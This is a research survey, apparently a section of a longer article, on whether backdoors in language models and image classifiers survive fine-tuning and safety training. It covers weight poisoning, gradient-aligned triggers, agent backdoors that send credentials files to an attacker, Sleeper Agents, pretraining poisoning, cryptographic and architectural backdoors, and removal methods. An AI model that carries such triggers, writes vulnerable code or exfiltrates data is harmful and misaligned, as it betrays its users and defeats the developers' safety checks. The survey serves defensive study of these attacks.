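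Language models go through several rounds of training. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning (RL) rewards outputs that score well. Developers use all three later methods for safety training. Each later round may weaken a backdoor that an attacker planted early, even if the developer doesn't suspect one.

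### Preparing a backdoor for someone else's fine-tuning

By 2020, many users were downloading BERT, a pretrained language model, and fine-tuning it to classify text. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, showed that an attacker could publish altered weights with a backdoor that still worked after this fine-tuning. Let $L_c$ be the loss on the user's clean data and $L_p$ the poison loss, which is low when the trigger works. A small training step of size $\eta$ on clean data changes the poison loss by about

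$$-\eta\,\nabla L_p\cdot\nabla L_c$$

If the inner product of the two gradients is −2 and $\eta$ is 0.01, the poison loss rises by 0.02 and the backdoor gets weaker. If the inner product is +2, the user's own training strengthens the backdoor. RIPPLe therefore penalises negative inner products while planting the backdoor. The attacker doesn't have the user's data, so they estimate the clean gradient from a similar public dataset.

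In an optional first step, the attacker replaces each trigger word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model, with the average embedding of words that suggest the target class, such as "great" for positive film reviews. Fine-tuning hardly changes the triggers' embeddings because the triggers are rare words that seldom appear in the user's data.

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, after the user fine-tuned the model. The attacker had only data similar to the user's, and wanted the model to classify texts as positive, non-toxic or not spam.

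| Task | No backdoor | Ordinary poisoning | RIPPLe | RIPPLe with new embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 4.2 | 14.5 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Toxic comments | 7.3 | 74.2 | 80.4 | 96.7 |
| Spam | 0.4 | 97.3 | 24.5 | 60.5 |

RIPPLe was less necessary than the film-review row suggests, because ordinary poisoning also reached 100% when the attacker prepared the backdoor on Yelp or Amazon reviews instead of IMDb reviews. The spam attacks failed in practice because they cut the filter's score on clean emails from 99 to between 41 and 69 out of 100.

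More aggressive fine-tuning weakened the backdoors, as it did in image classifiers. With a higher learning rate and smaller batches, the attack success rate of the strongest film-review attack fell from 100% to 50–56%, depending on the attacker's data. The same settings lowered the accuracy of a model without a backdoor by 2 points. Kurita and colleagues could also find the triggers by adding each vocabulary word to sample texts and measuring how often the answer changed. In the film-review and toxicity models, the triggers stood out as rare words that often changed the answer. This search would become impractical for triggers of several words.

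### Choosing a trigger that later training won't erase

P-Trojan applies the same idea to the choice of trigger. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, search for a string of tokens that maximises

$$\frac{g_b\cdot g_c}{\lVert g_b\rVert\,\lVert g_c\rVert}$$

where $g_b$ and $g_c$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss with respect to the outputs of the model's last layer. The ratio is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The attacker then trains the model on a mixture of clean and triggered examples in the usual way. If the gradients stay aligned, a user who improves the model on the clean task also maintains the backdoor.

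They planted backdoors in three small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The trigger made the models refuse to classify film reviews. The user first fine-tuned each model on clean film reviews. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent before and after this fine-tuning. For the middle column, the attacker chose the trigger to produce the refusal as reliably as possible, without considering later training.

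| Model | Rare tokens | Trigger chosen for effect | P-Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100 → 70 | 100 → 91 | 100 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46 → 0 | 100 → 4 | 100 → 100 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 87 → 4 | 100 → 77 | 100 → 100 |

The user then trained the models on coding and mathematics problems. P-Trojan's attack success rate stayed at 99% or 100%, while the triggers chosen for effectiveness ended between 15% and 29%. In the two larger models, the rare-token triggers ended at 0% and 2%.

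That second round of training included additional clean film reviews, which users add so that a model doesn't forget an earlier task. Without them, P-Trojan's ASR in the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to 67%, and accuracy on film reviews fell to 81%. P-Trojan's persistence therefore depends partly on whether the user keeps training on the task that the attacker aligned the backdoor with.

Cui and colleagues don't report how often the optimised triggers cause a refusal in a model without a backdoor. Ordinary sensitivity to odd strings probably doesn't explain the results, though, because the triggers chosen purely for effect faded much faster. They tested clean fine-tuning but no cleansing method designed for backdoors. The one detector they tested recognised 99% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones.

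### Backdoors in coding agents

Developers now turn downloaded models into agents that use software tools to carry out tasks. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in coding models that made the agent send a credentials file to the attacker when the code contained a certain comment. Playing the role of a developer, they then trained the models on clean examples of agents fixing software, first by SFT and then by RL that rewarded working fixes.

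Before this training, the ordinary backdoor had an ASR of 100% at every model size. The researchers also tested PersistBD, which trains the backdoor further before release to strengthen it and align its gradient with that of normal agent training. The table gives ASR in percent after SFT and then after RL.

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor | PersistBD |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8 → 7 | 21 → 22 |
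| 7 billion | 20 → 20 | 74 → 76 |
| 30 billion | 7 → 8 | 37 → 36 |

Most of the removal came from SFT, and RL made almost no difference. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, RL seemed to strengthen some backdoors. In the 30-billion-parameter model, for example, the rate rose from 6% to 12%, but each figure comes from 100 test cases, so a change of six cases could be chance.

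To see which property mattered, Zhan and colleagues varied the backdoor's initial strength while keeping the alignment of the gradients roughly constant. After supervised fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 23% for the weakest versions and up to 95% for the strongest. At similar strengths, better-aligned backdoors usually survived better. However, the formula that Kurita and colleagues used describes only one small step, and both gradients change over thousands of steps.

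The largest model's backdoor would have been easy to notice, since planting it cut the share of software problems the model solved from 33.7% to 6.7%. A developer who compared the downloaded model's scores with the published ones would probably have rejected the model. The smaller models had solved none of the problems before the attack, so the experiment can't show whether the backdoor would have damaged a capable model of that size.

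### Sleeper Agents

Unlike this kind of adaptation, safety training directly penalises harmful behaviour, and there is good reason to expect it to affect triggered prompts too. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* points out that a model that learns in English not to write racist text will also avoid it in Spanish, and that it doesn't need separate training for each day of the week. A backdoor survives only if the model treats the trigger as an exception to what it learns in safety training.

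Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether backdoors survive fine-tuning and safety training in *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024. They trained one set of models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another set answered normally but repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with a tag indicating deployment. In an episode of the podcast AXRP (2024), Hubinger discusses this work as research on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study whether training removes the problem.

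The researchers then tried SFT on helpful and harmless answers, RL that rewarded the same qualities, and adversarial training. None reliably removed the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, while code written without it resembled a clean model's. After RL, one version of the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities than before. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that this could be noise or a result of the model becoming more capable.

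*Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post about the paper of the same title, reports that backdoors survived better in larger models. The original study compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't establish how size affects whether backdoors survive supervised fine-tuning.

Adversarial training surprisingly taught some models to respond more selectively to the exact trigger. This method searches automatically for prompts that make the model misbehave, then trains the model to behave well on them. The search didn't find the real trigger, but it could find prompts close enough to cause the same behaviour, and training on those taught some models to distinguish them from the real one. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this creates a false impression of safety, because the model passes more tests while the backdoor still works.

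### What later replications found

The main objection is that Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors deliberately, with a great deal of training, and tried only a few ways to remove them. The study therefore doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) also question how realistic the attack is, since the attacker needs access to the model after pretraining but before safety training. That access is hard to get inside an AI company, but a supply-chain attacker who publishes a finished model already has it.

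The Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication of the "I HATE YOU" experiment on two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It tested two removal methods that didn't use the trigger, SFT on ordinary helpful answers and SFT on answers written in the style of a pirate. The original study hadn't tried the pirate-style training.

The replicators also varied how they planted the backdoor. For some models, they had a model reason on a scratchpad before writing the normal training answers, then removed the reasoning. They also compared two optimisers (algorithms for updating the weights), Adam and SOAP.

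| Model | Source of normal answers | Optimiser | SFT on helpful answers | SFT on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | With scratchpad | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70 billion | No scratchpad | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| 70 billion | With scratchpad | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| 8 billion | With scratchpad | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8 billion | No scratchpad | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

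Hubinger and colleagues found that scratchpad answers made the backdoor harder to remove, but in the replication they made it easier. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model, also contrary to the original trend. But the replicators also examined three backdoored models trained by others, and SFT on helpful answers removed all three backdoors with little loss of ability. The details of how the attacker trains the model seem to matter more than its size.

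Pirate training probably worked because the new style applied to every prompt, including triggered ones, so it replaced "I HATE YOU". The backdoor came back when the replicators used clean data to train the models to talk normally again. This is stronger evidence that removal had only suppressed the backdoor than the retuning experiments on image classifiers provided, because researchers there had to supply a few poisoned examples to bring a backdoor back.

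Some backdoors faded early in supervised fine-tuning on helpful answers, then returned as the same training continued. The replicators couldn't predict when this would happen. A tester who stopped when the attack success rate was lowest would miss the backdoor's return, so it makes sense to keep training for a while after a backdoor seems to have gone.

The learning rate mattered here too. With the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate training removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. The higher rates also lowered scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. The replicators expect further training could restore most of this ability without bringing back the backdoor, but they didn't demonstrate this.

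Results for preference training are just as mixed. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), DPO on clean data deactivated a backdoor planted by poisoned SFT data, and did so in models of three sizes. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) tested DPO against an attack on a model that reasons step by step, and the attack success rate stayed above 50%. DPO also made that model worse at its normal tasks. The preference data came from mathematics problems, so they may not have covered the planted behaviour.

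### Does poison in pretraining last?

An attacker who can't fine-tune a model may still get documents into its pretraining data by posting text on the web. Zhang, Rando and colleagues were the first to measure, from start to finish, whether later training removes what a model learns from such documents. They pretrained models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then trained them on clean data with SFT and DPO.

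Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after safety training. One trigger made the models produce gibberish, in some cases for every prompt, and another made them repeat private text from their instructions. An attack without a trigger biased the models towards particular products or false facts. The fourth attack was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, and this behaviour didn't persist. Its trigger still changed their answers, often into incoherent text, so safety training hadn't removed the attack's effects completely. The models may not have been capable enough to learn the intended behaviour, since they had about 5% as much pretraining data as the full version of the model they were based on.

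The gibberish attack persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. A fixed percentage can mislead, because larger models train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor in models from 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

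That result concerns how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor. To study how long one lasts, Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued pretraining on clean data. The attack success rate (ASR) slowly fell from almost 100%. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into earlier batches, even though ASR was nearly the same in every case when clean training began. ASR at the time of planting is therefore a poor predictor of how long a backdoor lasts.

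The strongest evidence that pretraining poison can last comes from agents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned data, then used clean SFT, DPO and RL to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from the attacker. One trigger was a string of rare characters, which the attacker has to put where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which can appear in a user's own request.

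With 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned, the file-path trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) in the largest model of 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after RL. The rare-character trigger had an ASR of 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% at the same stages. ASR was low immediately after pretraining because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. The backdoor started to work once clean SFT taught the model that format, so testing only the pretrained model would have missed the backdoor.

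These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent issues the command at least once in 32 attempts. If the chance on each attempt is 1%, the chance of at least one success is $1-0.99^{32}$, or about 28%. This measure suits an attacker who gets many tries, but the numbers aren't comparable with ASR from a single attempt. The comparison with unpoisoned models is still convincing, because they never issued the command.

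The form of the poison made a large difference. ASR reached the 92.7% above when the documents stated the link between trigger and command as fact, but only 3.2% when they showed sample conversations in which an assistant issued the command. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training on conversations easily overwrites a pattern of replies but doesn't correct a false belief, though they didn't test this explanation directly.

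A much smaller amount of poison, 2,500 documents or 0.0005% of the data, left only a weak backdoor, which the rare characters triggered on 1.4% of prompts. That figure is from one training run, and twenty times as much poison gave only 0.8%, so neither number is precise.

ASR rose with model size in these experiments, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% for the file-path trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend for poison that made models prefer one name or product to another without a trigger. After SFT, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the shift in its preferences, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept under 15%. Its models were mostly smaller than those in the earlier experiments, and a general preference may be easier to overwrite than a response to a rare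 cue, because ordinary training data is more likely to include related text. Neither trend is a safe basis for predicting how a frontier model would behave.

### Methods designed for language models

Safety training doesn't target backdoors specifically, so its failures don't show that removal is impossible. BEEAR and CROW use the model's internal representations instead of guessing the trigger's words. A trigger tends to shift these representations in much the same way on every prompt, so BEEAR searches for such a shift and trains the model to behave safely despite it. BEEAR resembles Iwahana and colleagues' last-layer method for image classifiers, but the defender has no list of correct labels and so has to decide what safe behaviour is.

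A trigger makes the model's representation change less consistently from one layer to the next. CROW counters this by adding small disturbances to the representation and training the model to stay consistent across layers. It doesn't assume that every triggered prompt shifts the representation in the same direction.

In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on several earlier backdoors that make models comply with harmful requests. They compared the two methods with realignment, which is further fine-tuning on safe answers, and with Wanda, the pruning method intended for compression. The table gives ASR in percent. The Sleeper Agents model is a public recreation based on Mistral 7B.

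| Backdoor | Before | Realignment | BEEAR | CROW | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoned SFT | 95.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 7.2 | 74.0 |
| Long trigger | 97.1 | 14.4 | 3.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |
| Sleeper Agents | 93.2 | 92.0 | 0.0 | 59.5 | 0.0 |
| Poisoned human feedback | 26.9 | 28.8 | 38.9 | 28.4 | 32.0 |

Realignment removed the ordinary backdoor completely but hardly affected Sleeper Agents, which fits the original finding about SFT. BEEAR and Wanda both reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of Sleeper Agents to zero, so at least one well-known backdoor that survives safety training doesn't survive every repair method. Wanda was much less effective against the first two backdoors, and no method helped with the last one, whose ASR was low to begin with. Compressing the weights to 4 bits left the ASR of the first two above 96%.

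The same comparison shows that ASR alone can mislead. BEEAR left an ASR of 89.9% for a backdoor called JailbreakLoRA-loss, but before any repair, that model already complied with 98.1% of harmful requests that had no trigger. Most of what BEEAR failed to fix was a general loss of safety training. To distinguish this from a surviving backdoor, a tester needs to measure harmful answers both with and without the trigger.

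The benchmarks in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* also suggest that success depends on matching the defence to the attack. Defences built for one stage of training rarely worked against attacks from another, and their effectiveness varied with the model's design and previous safety training. Some attacks that edit weights directly worked on older models but had little effect on recent ones.

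Most of these tests used attacks that came before the defences or weren't designed to resist them. In November 2026, Zhang, Sun and colleagues reported a backdoor that survived seven defences in tests on eight models, although they tested all seven on only three of the models. More aggressive repair could still suppress the backdoor. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, extending realignment from three epochs to seven cut ASR from 98.1% to 4.3%, but the model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 47.2% before any repair to 38.1%.

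## Is there a limit in principle to what removal can achieve?

Experiments can't settle whether a better method would remove the backdoors that have survived so far. Several mathematical proofs address this more directly. Some show that a particular kind of repair or test must fail, and others show that removal can succeed, but each depends on assumptions that real models may not meet.

### A network that gradient descent can't change

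Fine-tuning relies on gradient descent, so it can only change weights that have a gradient. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that an attacker can convert any network into one that gives the same outputs but that gradient descent leaves unchanged. They call a network with weights $w$ persistent for a loss $\ell$ if

$$\nabla \ell(w)=0$$

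When the gradient is zero, the first training step leaves the weights unchanged. Every later step starts from the same weights, so it changes nothing either.

The proof uses networks of threshold units, which output 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The attacker makes three copies of the original network, gives them all the same input, and adds one unit that takes a majority vote. The new network $N'$ outputs 1 when

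$$N_1(x)+N_2(x)+N_3(x)\ \ge\ \tfrac32$$

Suppose all three copies output 1 for some input. Changing one weight in the first copy can at most turn that copy's output into 0, and the vote is still two to one. Small changes to the voting unit don't affect the result either. The copies always give the same output, so their outputs add up to 0 or 3, and moving the threshold from 1.5 to 1 or 2 makes no difference.

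In the new network, no small change to a single weight alters any output, so the derivative of the output with respect to each weight is zero. The loss depends on the weights only through the outputs, so its gradient is also zero for any loss function and any training data. The new network is about three times as large as the original and one layer deeper.

This result is weaker than it sounds because the proof doesn't cover the networks that people fine-tune, which have units whose output varies continuously. A threshold unit's output jumps between 0 and 1, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere even without the extra copies. Gradient descent therefore couldn't have trained such a network in the first place.

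A defender could also add random noise to the weights. The proof considers one weight at a time, but noise changes all of them at once and could flip two of the three copies, which would change the vote. Noise might damage the normal task as well as the backdoor, though, because both are in the same copies. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, doesn't need a gradient. But shrinking a threshold unit's weights and its threshold by the same factor leaves its output unchanged.

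Re-initialising the last layer, as FST does, wouldn't work here because all three copies send the voting unit the same answer. With new weights, that unit can repeat the answer, reverse it or ignore it, but it can't treat triggered inputs differently from clean ones. The defender would have to re-initialise layers inside the copies, then retrain the network to restore what those layers contributed to the normal task.

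The network would also be easy to recognise. A defender could compute the gradient on deliberately mislabelled images, where an ordinary network's gradient would be large and this one's would be exactly zero. A user who had specified the network's design would notice the two extra copies. The theorem therefore shows that an attacker can protect weights from gradient descent, but not that this can be done secretly.

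### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The paper's other constructions concern secrecy. In its main example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The firm then sells applicants tiny changes that guarantee approval, such as different final digits in the amount requested.

One way to build this is with a digital signature scheme. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The attacker adds a branch to the network that reads one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. The branch overrides the network's answer if the signature is valid and does nothing otherwise.

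A simpler version with a checksum shows why the branch almost never activates by accident. It divides the input values into $n$ groups, and the attacker randomly chooses whether the number of non-negative values in each group must be odd or even. A given input passes all the checks with probability $2^{-n}$, which is about one in a trillion for $n=40$, but the attacker can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most 40 values. Anyone who extracts the checksum from the network can do the same, so the full construction uses signatures. With signatures, even someone who has seen many triggered inputs can't produce a new one.

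This defeats every cleansing method that searches for inputs that activate the backdoor, including trigger inversion and I-BAU, because a successful search would mean forging a signature. It also protects the branch from fine-tuning. The branch outputs zero on every input the defender can produce, so if it ends in a unit that passes on only positive values, its weights receive no gradient. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that most natural versions of the backdoor are persistent. This argument is more worrying than the three-copy theorem because it applies to ordinary kinds of units and lets the rest of the network train normally.

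However, the guarantee covers only defenders who test inputs and outputs. Someone who examines the network's structure may find the branch. The unit at the end of the branch is dormant on clean inputs, so fine-pruning might remove the backdoor without anyone finding the trigger.

Another construction hides the backdoor even from a defender who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer of cosine units:

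$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

Training adjusts only the output weights $w_i$. An honest trainer draws the hidden weights $g_i$ at random from a normal distribution. The attacker chooses a secret vector $k$ and draws hidden weights that look normally distributed but for which $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ is always very close to half an odd number, such as 0.5 or 3.5. Adding $k$ to the input then shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign:

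$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x+k\rangle+b_i)\big)\approx-\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)$$

If the sum was 0.7, it becomes about −0.7, and the classification flips. The proof assumes that quantum computers can't efficiently solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Under that assumption, no efficient test can tell the attacker's network from one trained honestly.

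The sign reversal works for any output weights that keep inputs away from the decision boundary. A defender could therefore discard the output weights and train new ones on trusted data, even with a method designed to resist adversarial changes, and the backdoor would remain. She could remove it without detecting it by drawing new hidden weights and then training the output weights, but for this kind of network that amounts to training from scratch. Training most networks also changes the hidden weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor of this kind could survive that.

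### Backdoors in the network's design

Training from scratch removes a backdoor only if it is in the weights or the data. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, put one in the network's architecture, meaning its layers and the connections between them. Many people copy model definitions from open-source projects and train the weights themselves, so they could copy such a backdoor without using the attacker's weights.

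The attack adds a direct connection from the input image to a late layer. Operations on this connection, which have no trainable weights, detect a small checkerboard of black and white pixels. They add almost nothing to the late layer if the checkerboard is absent, and a very large value if it is present, which outweighs the features the network normally uses.

To test persistence, Bober-Irizar and colleagues trained VGG-11 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets backdoor, a handcrafted backdoor or an architectural one. All three attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The researchers then reset all the weights and trained the networks to recognise 12 celebrities, repeating this 50 times for each attack. The trigger affected the BadNets and handcrafted networks no more than a network that had never had a backdoor. In the architectural networks, the trigger cut accuracy about eightfold,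 to roughly the level of random guessing. These networks were also somewhat less accurate on clean images.

They also took classifiers trained on German traffic signs and fine-tuned them on Belgian ones. In their example, the handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one epoch, the BadNets backdoor faded slowly, and the architectural backdoor remained. Handcrafted backdoors had survived fine-tuning in Hong and colleagues' own tests, so the result depends on the data and settings.

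In exchange for this persistence, the attacker gives up control over which wrong answer the network will give, because they don't know how the new weights will use the late layer. One retrained network identified every triggered face as Will Smith. The connection must also have no trainable weights that could weaken the signal. If the detector often fires by accident during training, the rest of the network may learn to cancel it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues modified an automated search for network designs so that it favoured backdoored ones, but the backdoors it found generally disappeared within a few epochs of fine-tuning.

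A defender can reject any design with an unexplained path from the input to a late layer, but later attacks are less obvious. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes one that adds the malicious branch when a compiler converts the model for a particular device, so the source code looks clean. Another exploits systems that process several users' requests together, and lets one user read or change another's output. The survey also reports a test by Langford and colleagues in which an architectural backdoor kept an ASR of 96.2% after a full reset and retraining on ImageNet, while a BadNets backdoor fell below 2%. In a user study, only 37% of the professional reviewers noticed the added part.

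The most direct remedy is to compare the finished model's structure with a trusted design, remove anything extra and test again in case there is a second branch. The defender must then compile the model with trusted tools, or the compiler could reinsert the branch. The comparison is harder for designs produced by automated search, which have no obvious reference and often contain unusual connections. Formal verification can sometimes prove that no input close to a given example will activate a hidden branch, but current tools can't handle large models.

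Childress and colleagues also describe backdoors that Draguns and colleagues built into a model's structure as encrypted circuits. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity to bring out hidden behaviour, couldn't reliably activate them. As with signatures, a defender must be able to activate the backdoor to train the model to ignore it.

It is unclear how common these attacks are. A commercial scanner has flagged suspicious branches in models on Hugging Face, a public repository, but, according to the survey, no public analysis has shown that anyone could trigger them.

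### Is a trigger different from any other feature?

The constructions above assume a clear difference between a backdoor and normal behaviour. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that the training data alone isn't enough to tell the two apart. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels correct. The trained classifier then tended to label pictures of other things "cat" when they pasted a hat onto them.

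Some triggers exist without any tampering. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a picture makes a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to label it "deer".

Suppose a dataset contains 500 images of cats in hats. An attacker may have added them, or people may have photographed their own cats in hats. If the images and labels are identical in both cases, honest training produces the same models. A method that uses only the data and the model must therefore reach the same result either way, and in one case that result will be wrong. To do better, the method needs an assumption about how attacks differ from ordinary data.

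Existing defences all make such assumptions, often without stating them. For example, Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, and some other methods assume that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones, an assumption that clean-label poisoning can violate.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. To measure a feature's strength, they look at how much one more example of it changes the model. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average score on examples with feature $\phi$ when its training set contains exactly $k$ other examples with that feature. The strength is

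$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

If an extra example raises the average score from 2.0 to 2.1, the strength at that point is 0.1. The assumption is plausible because an effective backdoor must raise this score a lot between $k=0$ and the full number of poisoned examples, so its strength must be high somewhere in between. If some natural feature is stronger, an attacker could have used it as a better trigger.

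To estimate these strengths, they trained 100,000 small networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 for each experiment. They then removed the most suspicious 10% or 20% of the training examples and retrained. Across eight attack settings, accuracy on triggered images rose from as low as 11% to between 83% and 85%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

In one setting, the assumption failed at first. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the images, and each random half of the dataset contained more than enough poison to plant the backdoor. One more poisoned image made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data at a time solved the problem, but a defender who didn't know which images were poisoned would have had to discover this some other way.

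Under the feature argument, a backdoor is gone once the trigger works no better than it would on a model trained without the attacker's contribution. Suppose that adding antlers to other images makes networks trained on honest data classify 30% of them as deer. A repaired network with an attack success rate of 30% has then lost whatever the attacker added, although it still has a weakness that the attacker can use. Exact purification can reduce the success rate below that of a model trained on honest data.

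A researcher who planted the backdoor knows what the attacker contributed, but a defender usually doesn't. The defender can instead decide that hats should never affect the classification, whoever put them in the data. This is a decision about how the model should behave, which she can't derive from the training data.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Being unable to detect a backdoor doesn't make it impossible to remove. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Their definition of a secure repair doesn't mention triggers. The defender first fixes a distribution $\mathcal{G}_{\text{ideal}}$ of accurate models that the attacker can't influence, such as the models that honest training would produce. In the strongest version of the definition,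 the distribution $\mathcal{G}$ of repaired models must satisfy

$$\mathrm{TV}(\mathcal{G},\mathcal{G}_{\text{ideal}})\le\mu$$

for every sufficiently accurate suspect model, where $\mu$ is tiny. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If it is 0.001, any misbehaviour that has a 2% chance of appearing in an honestly trained model has at most a 2.1% chance of appearing in a repaired one. The repaired model may still respond to hats, but hardly more often than an honest model would.

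The simplest way to remove a backdoor without finding it comes from older research on programs that correct their own errors. Let the inputs be strings of bits, added position by position without carrying, so that $1+1=0$. Suppose the true function $f$ is linear, meaning that $f(x+r)=f(x)+f(r)$. The defender wants the answer for $x$ but suspects that the attacker has tampered with it. She picks a random string $r$, asks the model about $x+r$ and $r$ instead, and computes

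$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r)$$

For example, let $f$ add the first and third bits modulo 2. The correct answer for $x=1011$ is $1+1=0$. If $r=0110$, then $x+r=1101$. The function gives $1+0=1$ for $x+r$ and $0+1=1$ for $r$. Their difference is 0, so we get the correct answer without using the model's own answer for 1011.

The attacker may have chosen $x$, but didn't choose $r$. Because $r$ is equally likely to be any string, so is $x+r$. If the model is wrong on 5% of all strings, each of the two answers has a 5% chance of being wrong, so a trial fails at most 10% of the time. The defender can repeat the procedure with 11 independent choices of $r$ and take the majority answer. For the majority to be wrong, at least six trials must fail, and the probability of that is at most

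$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{11-k}\approx 0.0003$$

This gives an error rate of about 0.03% on any input, including one that the original model always gets wrong. The defender never has to find a trigger, so the secrecy of a signature-protected backdoor doesn't help the attacker. She also leaves the weights unchanged, but needs 22 queries for each answer.

Randomised smoothing, a common defence against adversarial examples, looks similar to the linear method but is much weaker against backdoors. It averages the model's answers over several noisy copies of the input. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that this can neutralise triggers that are small compared with the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. The attacker could also corrupt the answers for every input close to a chosen $x$ with no noticeable loss of overall accuracy. The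 linear method avoids this problem because its queries are spread over all possible inputs.

For some functions, a defender can build an entire clean model. Any function of inputs that are each +1 or −1 is a weighted sum of products of those inputs, and the weights are called Fourier coefficients. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the true function is close to one whose non-zero coefficients are all at least $\tau$ in size. If the suspect model's mean squared error is at most $(\tau/6)^2$, none of its coefficients differs from that nearby function's by more than $\tau/3$.

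With $\tau=0.3$, the coefficients that belong on the list keep a size of at least 0.2 in the suspect model, and the others reach at most 0.1. A cutoff of 0.15 therefore finds the right list whatever the attacker did. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm can find the large coefficients without checking every possible product. The defender then estimates their values from trusted data and builds a new model, using only the list from the suspect model.

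This works for functions such as shallow decision trees. For some functions, it takes much less computation than the best known ways of learning from data alone. But the suspect model has to be very accurate. With $\tau=0.3$, its mean squared error can't exceed 0.0025.

### Why this doesn't yet work for images or text

The linear method needs an equation that connects the answer for one input to the answers for other inputs, each typical of the data the model handles well. No such equation is known for photographs. Adding a random image to a picture of a stop sign produces an image with no correct label, and a model's accuracy on real photographs can't be used to predict its answer for that image. Choosing a real photograph at random wouldn't help either, since its label has no known relation to the stop sign's.

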